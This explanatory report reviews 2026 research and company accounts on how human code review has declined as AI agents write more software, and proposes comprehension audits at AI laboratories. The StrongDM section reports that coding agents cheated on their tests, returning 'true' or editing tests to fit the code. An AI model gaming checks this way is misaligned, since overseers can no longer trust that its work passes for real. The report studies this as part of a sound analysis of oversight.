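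The 42 accounts that Bodkin and colleagues call "fleet operators" each had at least 300 pull requests merged in at least one of the quarters studied. The name suggests people running many agents, but the researchers did not check whether the accounts used AI. The review rate for these accounts fell from about half to below 30%, and to 20% by June. In repositories active in every quarter, it fell less, to a median of 40%. Weighted by contributors, the rate did not fall. It was between 37% and 45% in early 2024 and between 43% and 47% in the spring of 2026.

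In the combined monthly figures for all three groups, people reviewed about 76% of merged pull requests in early 2024 and 68% in June 2026. Without the 42 accounts, the rate barely changed, from 77.5% to 77.1%. Nearly all of the decline therefore comes from these accounts, whose share of merged pull requests grew from about 5% to 15%. Most other contributors seem to have kept their review habits.

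Reviewers did write fewer comments per line of code. In reviewed pull requests without detected AI, human comments fell from 4.0 per 1,000 changed lines to 1.8, and for AI work the June figure was 1.4. Much of the change comes from larger pull requests, although Bodkin and colleagues take it as a sign of reduced attention. Their totals imply that the average reviewed pull request without detected AI grew from about 370 lines to 600, while comments on it fell by about a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.10. The growth in size explains the rest of the drop in comments per line. Some of the added lines may also need little comment, because the count includes generated files and code copied from other projects.

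### Whether reviewers become more lenient

Two other studies of public GitHub data seem to contradict each other. In the first, *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents during 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later part. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of people's reviews. Over roughly the same months, reviewers in the same repositories approved a falling share of pull requests written by people, so they had not become more lenient in general.

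Yu and colleagues think habit explains the rise in approval rates better than justified trust, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But that pattern would appear under either explanation. Reviewers who find fewer faults will approve more often and comment less, and there may have been fewer faults to find, since all four agents in the study were updated during the year. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality, which they would need to distinguish the two explanations. Reviews also came later, a median of 13.5 hours after a pull request opened instead of 3.9. Reviewers may have had longer queues, but the delay doesn't show how long they spent reading.

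*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite trend. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests written by agents had no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen close to the level for pull requests written by people, about 14%.

Both trends could be real. Yu and colleagues studied only pull requests that someone reviewed, so more agent work could be getting reviewed while the typical review gets lighter. The periods studied also differ. Developers may have merged agents' work unread when the tools were new and set up ordinary review later.

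The answer also depends on who counts as a reviewer. When a developer asks an agent for a change and the agent opens the pull request, the developer's review can look like a colleague's. Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agents' pull requests had been examined only by the developer who invoked the agent, while 21.5% of people's pull requests had no independent reader. People review agents' work independently more often than each other's if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less often if she counts as the author. Her review of work she delegated is useful, but it doesn't give the team a second reader.

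### More code than finished software

If people can review only a limited amount of code, faster writing should increase the amount of finished software by less than the amount of code written. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this with data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because a developer from the same year might have been using AI without leaving a trace.

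Combined, autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) to 2.8 times its earlier level, pull requests to 2.5 times and lines of code to 17.3 times. The number of projects a developer worked on rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, and the number of releases (packaged versions that users can install) to 1.3 times.

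Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with effort at the current stage. Their results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the human work of reviewing and combining it. If human effort at a stage stays fixed, the most that unlimited input from the previous stage can multiply its output by is

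(1 − θ)^(σ / (σ − 1)),

where σ is the elasticity and θ is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. With σ at 0.25 and θ at 0.5, unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%.

Human review is a plausible bottleneck, but the data do not separate its effect from other explanations. A developer can greatly improve one project without working on a second, and can put 50 changes in a release instead of 20. Either would make the counts of projects and releases grow more slowly, even if nothing delayed the work. The release results also cover only developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool.

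The researchers' figures from four app marketplaces suggest that more code has not yet led to much more useful software. The number of new apps rose, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them.

Developers at the company He and colleagues studied got past the bottleneck partly by relying on automated review, so merged pull requests could double without a matching increase in human attention. Whether that was a real gain depends on the quality of the code that people no longer read.

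### Whether less human review has meant worse code

The earliest signs of bad code did not worsen at the company. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly, and developers' own shares of reverts did not rise when they adopted AI. The researchers also checked whether a developer who opened an AI pull request went on to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week. This happened 5.3 percentage points more often than after other pull requests, but new features also followed 4.8 points more often. Developers who opened AI pull requests were therefore busier in general, not especially with repairs.

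*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) reports a similar result for open-source projects. Automated build and test results stayed stable after the projects adopted AI. Bug fixes became a larger share of changes, apparently because the projects made fewer other changes.

He and colleagues conclude only that their figures are evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This caution is reasonable, because a revert happens only if somebody notices a fault and decides to undo the whole change. When an agent can write a repair in minutes, people have less reason to revert. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, the number of bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests and 1.4 times for reverts. The additional fixes may repair old faults or new ones. Part of the rise may also come from AI tools writing clearer titles, because the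 researchers used titles to sort pull requests by type.

The test for follow-up fixes is also coarse. Authors opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week of about 45% of all pull requests, and many of those fixes must have been unrelated to the earlier change. The share of AI pull requests rose fastest after November 2025, and the data end in April 2026, so faults that take a year to cause trouble could not have appeared.

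Even a perfect count of faults wouldn't show that human review was unnecessary, because automated review spread as human review declined. Quality could stay the same if AI reviewers caught the faults people used to catch. A more direct test would compare later faults in pull requests that people reviewed with faults in similar ones they didn't, whereas He and colleagues compared AI work with other work. The more direct test would be difficult because teams tend to send their riskiest changes to people, which could make human review look harmful.

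Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study that suggests code review matters. In the three open-source projects it covered, participation in review predicted how many defects appeared after release. The study predates AI reviewers, so it doesn't measure how much human review adds when an automated reviewer has already checked the change.

**Complexity.** Code can work correctly while becoming harder to change, so nobody has a reason to revert it. A 2026 study by He and colleagues of open-source projects that adopted Cursor found faster development in the short term and greater complexity in the long term. Another study from that year found that code written by agents was rewritten more often. These results agree with the rise in complexity that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found after projects adopted agents. However, a controlled experiment found no such penalty when other developers later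 extended code written with AI. The evidence leans towards growing complexity, but these studies compare projects or code with and without AI, so they don't show whether more human review would have prevented the increase.

Reviewing a colleague's change is one of the main ways developers learn how their shared code works. Bodkin and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned a new programming library. Those with AI were worse afterwards at understanding the library's concepts, reading code and debugging, and on average they were not significantly faster. The experiment studied writing code, not reviewing it, but someone who neither writes nor reads a change has even less chance to learn from it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that he "barely" looks at raw code any more.

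Agarwal and colleagues used 3,100 blog posts and online discussions to build a theory of how the loss could compound. In this theory, a heavy load leads to shallow reviews, which leave people understanding the code less well, and that makes their next reviews worse. The theory is based on what practitioners believe and argue, and nobody has yet tested it as a whole. Reverts would be a poor test, since people who understand less of their code are also less likely to notice what should be reverted. Bodkin and colleagues propose measuring understanding directly, by having auditors question the people responsible for a change.

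**Security.** A program with a security fault can work as its users expect until an attacker finds the fault, so a low revert rate is very weak evidence that code is secure. He and colleagues did not measure security faults, nor did Bodkin and colleagues or Demirer and colleagues. The practitioners whose writing Agarwal and colleagues analysed disagree about how well automated review finds such faults. Some say it finds vulnerabilities that span several files, which people struggle to find, while others have seen it confidently report a serious flaw in safe code. A team that relies on automated review would need to test it with known faults, because its record of reverts can't show which faults the review missed.

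## How companies have changed their rules on human review

At the company that ordered its developers to double their output, the share of code that people reviewed shrank as the volume grew. Other companies have changed their rules on human review. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026) describes how the team that makes Claude Code changed its rules. McCarthy's *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026) describes a team at StrongDM, a security software company, that does without most human review, and Lopopolo's *Harness engineering* (2026) describes a team at OpenAI that does the same. Amazon tightened its rules after an outage at its cloud business, AWS.

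| Team | Rule before | Rule now |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code team, Anthropic | People review everything | Claude checks style, bugs and tests; people review where their expertise matters |
| StrongDM's AI team | None; the team began in July 2025 | People must not write or review code |
| A product team at OpenAI | None published; the project began in August 2025 | People may review a pull request but don't have to |
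| AWS | Staff did not always review each other's AI output | A peer must review access to live systems |

These are the companies' own accounts, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon all sell coding agents. None of the four companies has published fault counts from before and after it changed its review rules.

### Anthropic: experts review what they know best

Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code, explains the new rule by saying that writing code rarely slows her team down any more, but checking, code review and security do. People still review three kinds of change: a lawyer judges legal risk, specialists read security-sensitive code, and product managers and designers judge whether a feature is good. Fung expects this list to change with each new model.

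She does not explain who decides whether a change needs an expert, and the rule depends on that decision. She advises managers to track how soon new staff become productive, how long pull requests take, and how many commits Claude helped with. All three measures could improve while faults increased, although she does warn against mistaking output for success.

Her team has also changed two habits that used to support review. Engineers discuss designs in prototypes and pull requests instead of writing documents beforehand, and they ask Claude about the code before looking for its author. Both changes save time, but reviewers now start with less shared knowledge of why the code is being changed.

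### StrongDM: tests that the agent can't see

StrongDM's rule began as a hunch. In late 2024, Justin McCarthy, the company's technology chief, and two colleagues noticed that a new version of Claude 3.5 could work on code for a long time without accumulating errors. They later wrote "Hands off!" into their charter in the team's first hour.

The first attempts failed because the agent cheated on its tests. An agent can pass a narrow test with a program that always returns "true", and if it can edit the tests, it can make them fit the code. So the team wrote "scenarios", descriptions of what a user wants to do from start to finish, and often stored them outside the code. To run them safely, it built working copies of services such as Slack, Jira and Google Docs, where it can run thousands of scenarios an hour. An AI model then judges the results. The team measures "satisfaction", the share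 of all these runs that would probably satisfy the user.

If 970 of 1,000 runs pass, satisfaction is 97%, whether the other 30 contain a misspelled label or a way to steal passwords. The scenarios also cover only what somebody thought to describe, which is a serious limit for security software because attackers look for flaws that its makers didn't anticipate. McCarthy reports no fault rates that would show how many faults the scenarios miss.

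This team still spends time managing the work it delegates, but on scenarios and test systems instead of on reading code. It also spends a lot on computing. McCarthy suggests that a team has room for improvement if it spends less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI use, or about $250,000 per engineer over 250 working days.

Willison, who saw a demonstration, described a team in which nobody looks at the code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that this practice upends the usual way of assigning responsibility for software, and that regulation isn't ready for it. If faulty code causes a customer a loss, no engineer can testify to having read it and judged it safe.

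### OpenAI: corrections are cheap

The OpenAI team started from an empty repository and decided that people would write none of the code. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines of code from roughly 1,500 pull requests. According to Tessl, which interviewed team member Ryan Lopopolo, there was more code than the engineers could review when the third engineer joined.

The volume of code made it impractical for people to review everything. A million lines over 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines each, and each engineer averaged 3.5 pull requests a day, so reading it all would have meant about 2,300 lines per engineer per day. Instead, Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents for reviews, and revises until they all approve. It often merges the result itself.

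Lopopolo defends the rule by arguing that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", though he says the same rule would be irresponsible on a team that produced less. His argument works for faults that someone notices and an agent can repair, but it is weaker for a leak of customer data, which no later correction can undo. The product's users were hundreds of OpenAI's own staff and some outside testers, so a fault probably did less damage than it would have in a public product.

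For a while, the engineers spent the time they saved on review cleaning up after the agents, which copied poor patterns they found in the code. Removing what the engineers called "AI slop" took every Friday, a fifth of their week. They then wrote their preferences down as fixed rules, and agents now search for violations and propose repairs. A person can review most of these repairs in under a minute. Lopopolo estimates that the product took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but nobody built it by hand for comparison. He says the team doesn't know whether the design will stay coherent over years, and he warns against expecting the same results elsewhere without a similar investment in tools.

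### Amazon: a second person after an outage

In December 2025, an engineer using Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, interrupted an AWS service that shows customers their spending. Anonymous employees told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening. Amazon blames a misconfigured role that gave the engineer broader permissions than expected, and says any tool or manual action could have caused the same interruption. It still introduced "mandatory peer review for production access". TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* reports that Amazon's own Kiro users had not always had a colleague review the AI's output.

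Peer review is the remedy under either explanation of the outage, because a colleague might have noticed the agent's plan or the excessive permissions. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule applies when an agent requests access.

A second case at Amazon is disputed. Its shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, one of which locked customers out of checkout for six hours. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical systems. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports a 90-day "code safety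 reset" on 335 systems, with two reviews before each deployment.

Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. Both sides could be right about the rule, since a requirement for two reviews of every change to a critical system isn't specific to AI. The AWS rule is better evidence that a company tightened human review, because Amazon itself announced it.

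A rule that requires human review only for AI-written code would not have caught the one AI-related incident in March. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki, and the agent wrote no code.

### Research code inside the AI laboratories

A fault in the code that trains an AI model can be harder to repair than one in a shop's checkout, which can be fixed the same day. The fault may end up in the model, and Bodkin and colleagues point out that removing it can mean training the model again, if anyone detects it at all. They have collected what AI laboratories and their staff say about reading such code.

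Anthropic reported that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work, and that AI at least collaborated on more than 90%. "Leads" means the AI completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. A person can do this without understanding how the result works. Google similarly describes 75% of its new code as AI-generated and approved by engineers, but this figure doesn't show whether anyone read the code.

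OpenAI has published figures on its researchers' productivity, the speed of their experiments and how often they have to intervene in an agent's work. According to Bodkin and colleagues, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic measures how well staff understand what the agents produce, and neither has said what level of its published figures would make it slow down. Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

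Some staff say they have passed that point. One Anthropic employee wrote of days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, the OpenAI researcher who barely looks at code, believes his colleagues are losing "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of research done by models. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as "roon", sees no choice but to have one copy of GPT-6 Astra read what another has written, and says this changed in the last model generation or so. Bodkin and colleagues quote these three people in support of a proposal, so the quotes don't show how common the experience is. But all three work where agents are strongest, and people elsewhere may have the same problem later.

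Anthropic's staff also rely on automated checks for much of their oversight. In July 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, published a scale of how far organisations have adopted AI, and placed Anthropic on step 3, "pushing toward 4". As Bodkin and colleagues describe the scale, development at step 3 is automated and people manage only the exceptions, with automatic reviews and control over the agents' inputs as safeguards. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents itself, and hundreds or thousands of them run. Neither step requires anyone to show that they understand the work. People who manage only the exceptions could miss an error that no automated check recognises, because they depend on something to flag it.

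### Whether anyone has to understand the code

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes how far apart positions on human code review have moved. One researcher has announced "the end of code review", arguing that agents now outdo human inspection, and StrongDM forbids human review. OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, and Debian, a volunteer project that makes an operating system, require a person to review every pull request.

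One argument for less human review is that tired people do it badly. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports that Amazon's top security engineer considers human-in-the-loop oversight broken because people are "not terribly consistent". Amazon had just made peer review mandatory, but that is a different job. A colleague can think about an occasional request for access to live systems, while someone approving the hundredth similar prompt probably won't.

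The main argument for keeping human review is that someone has to know what the software is supposed to do, decide whether a change belongs in it, and answer for the consequences. This argument doesn't depend on how many faults people find. A developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed called code review "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product", and for that reason hesitated to let his review agent run by itself. Better automated review would not change his mind, because finding more faults would not help him understand the product.

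The two sides are partly answering different questions. One is whether people or AI reviewers find more faults, which a company could settle by planting known faults and counting how many each finds. The other, whether people need to understand the code, is harder to settle. Fung's team can ask Claude how something works when they need to know, which may be enough on most days. But someone who has never understood the code has little basis for judging Claude's answer, and will need that judgement most when Claude has made a mistake.

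Newman and colleagues studied how reviewers are adapting at a large software company where nearly everyone has access to AI tools. They interviewed 24 developers, most of them with especially heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. About 9% of those invited to the survey responded.

| Since colleagues began writing code with AI | Agree, or more | Disagree, or less |
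|---|---|---|
| My reviews focus more on design and purpose | 71% | 14% |
| Keeping up with reviews is more difficult | 56% | 22% |
| Reviewing leaves me more mentally drained | 56% | 24% |
| Authors can't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| My review is less thorough than I wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Review is less useful for understanding the code | 43% | 38% |

The first row looks like the division of labour that Fung describes, with AI finding the small faults and people judging the design. Some interviewees welcomed it for that reason. Others had stopped reading every line because there were too many, and the survey results don't distinguish between the two. The last row is split almost evenly, and the difference could be due to chance, so it isn't clear that developers as a group have lost this benefit of review.

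Of the respondents, 82% had used AI for reviewing, and 78% of those asked thought it had improved the quality of their reviews. But people who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up, perhaps because those with the longest queues are the most likely to try it. Over half also said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. Nobody compared these opinions with actual faults, but they don't fit well with the claim that agents have already made human review unnecessary.

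The interviews also suggest that some authors leave their own checking to the reviewer. One reviewer tried to coach a colleague's agent through the colleague and ended up with "more responsibility on the people who are reviewing and zero responsibility on the authors". The problem appears milder in the survey, where respondents said that authors ignored their comments less often than before.

### What the remedies cost in human time

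Half the respondents in that survey reviewed code for at least 6 hours a week. The table compares several ways companies can reduce this load, using a hypothetical team that merges 100 pull requests a week and spends an average of 20 minutes reviewing each one.

| Rule | Reviewers' hours a week | Authors' extra hours | Pull requests no colleague reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 33 | 0 | 0 |
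| Authors check first for 10 minutes, which saves the reviewer 5 | 25 | 17 | 0 |
| Merge no more than 60 a week | 20 | 0 | 0, but 40 changes wait |
| Review the riskiest 20, for 30 minutes each | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| Review 10 at random | 3 | 0 | 90 |

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes three companies that use Claude Code's auto mode and focus human review on actions where a mistake would be hard to undo. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto leaves auto mode and checks each command himself when he works on live infrastructure. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer lets agents write code unattended but reads every review that Claude drafts for a colleague before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let Claude send messages to other people without asking first.

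The saving is large, but someone has to decide correctly which changes need careful review. Reviewers used to read a colleague's work less closely if that colleague had a record of being careful. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues said this no longer works because he can't tell how much of a change its author has thought about. He now treats every pull request as if an intern had written it.

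**Sampling.** Random reading can't protect against a particular fault, since nine in ten pull requests in the last row go through unread. It can tell a team how its unread code is doing. If a share f of the changes is faulty, the chance that n random readings include at least one faulty change is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

A team that reviews by risk could also read five of its 80 low-risk pull requests each week, which would take under two hours. If 5% of the low-risk pull requests had serious faults, there would be a 96% chance of at least one faulty change among the 65 read over 13 weeks. If the reader recognised the fault, the team would learn that its sorting was failing.

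**Limits and checks by authors.** A limit on volume lets people review every change, but it gives up some of the output that agents made possible. Limits on the size of each change are more common. They don't reduce the total amount of code, but they make each change easier for a reviewer to follow. When authors check their own changes before review, the team in the table spends 42 hours in total instead of 33. The extra time is spent by the author, who knows what the change was for but otherwise has the least reason to look at it.

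Newman and colleagues asked developers which remedies they had used or seen, and which two had helped most. Widely used remedies get more votes whether or not they work better, so the last column divides each remedy's votes by the number of people who knew it.

| Remedy | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful | Votes as a share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, or sessions to share knowledge and tools | 12% | 10% | 83% |
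| Explain the purpose of a change to reviewers | 36% | 26% | 72% |
| Authors review their own change first | 41% | 27% | 66% |
| Block changes above a certain size | 18% | 11% | 61% |
| Write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% | 48% |
| Assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% | 35% |

Assigning more reviewers, the remedy that takes the most human time, ranks last. The order of the others is rough, since someone who had seen only two remedies could vote for both without being impressed by either. A remedy that helps reviewers also doesn't necessarily reduce faults. Still, two of the top three require the author to do more before a colleague starts reading.

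### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the people, whereas the remedies above all concern the code. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors pick a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it without telling the team. At short notice, they then call a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes in which the people responsible explain what they built, why they chose that design and how it can fail. The team may use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions.

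At least one person on the team must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work, but nobody has to explain a model's inner workings beyond what the field understands. The auditors grade what the team understood when it approved the work, so studying for the meeting shouldn't count. If the team fails, the laboratory must stop releasing or using anything that depends on the work until the team has learned what it was missing. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release.

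The auditors would examine only a sample, whose size comes from the formula for random readings. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. With few audits, a laboratory could discover that many of its staff had lost track of their work, but it would probably miss the problem if it were confined to a single team.

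For a three-month pilot with 22 audits, Bodkin and colleagues estimate about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the auditors' training and access to systems. That is about 45 hours per audit for the auditor and 7 for the audited team, which would need far longer to read all the code. The estimate also leaves out the larger amount of time that people would spend before the audit, understanding work they would otherwise have approved unread.

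Bodkin and colleagues expect people to check more carefully if they know they might be audited, and cite the study of airline pilots by Mosier and colleagues. In that study, pilots who felt accountable tended to check more, but those who were merely told they were accountable did not. An audit with real consequences might make people feel accountable, or it might lead them to rehearse their answers. To prevent rehearsal, Bodkin and colleagues propose short notice, follow-up questions and a ban on punishing individuals. Auditors may also hesitate to fail a laboratory that pays them, so Bodkin and colleagues would prefer that regulators require the audits and that someone other than the laboratory choose the auditors.

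No laboratory has tried such an audit yet. A pilot could show what the audits cost and whether two auditors give the same grades. But Bodkin and colleagues concede that if every team passed, the pilot wouldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the audit was too easy.
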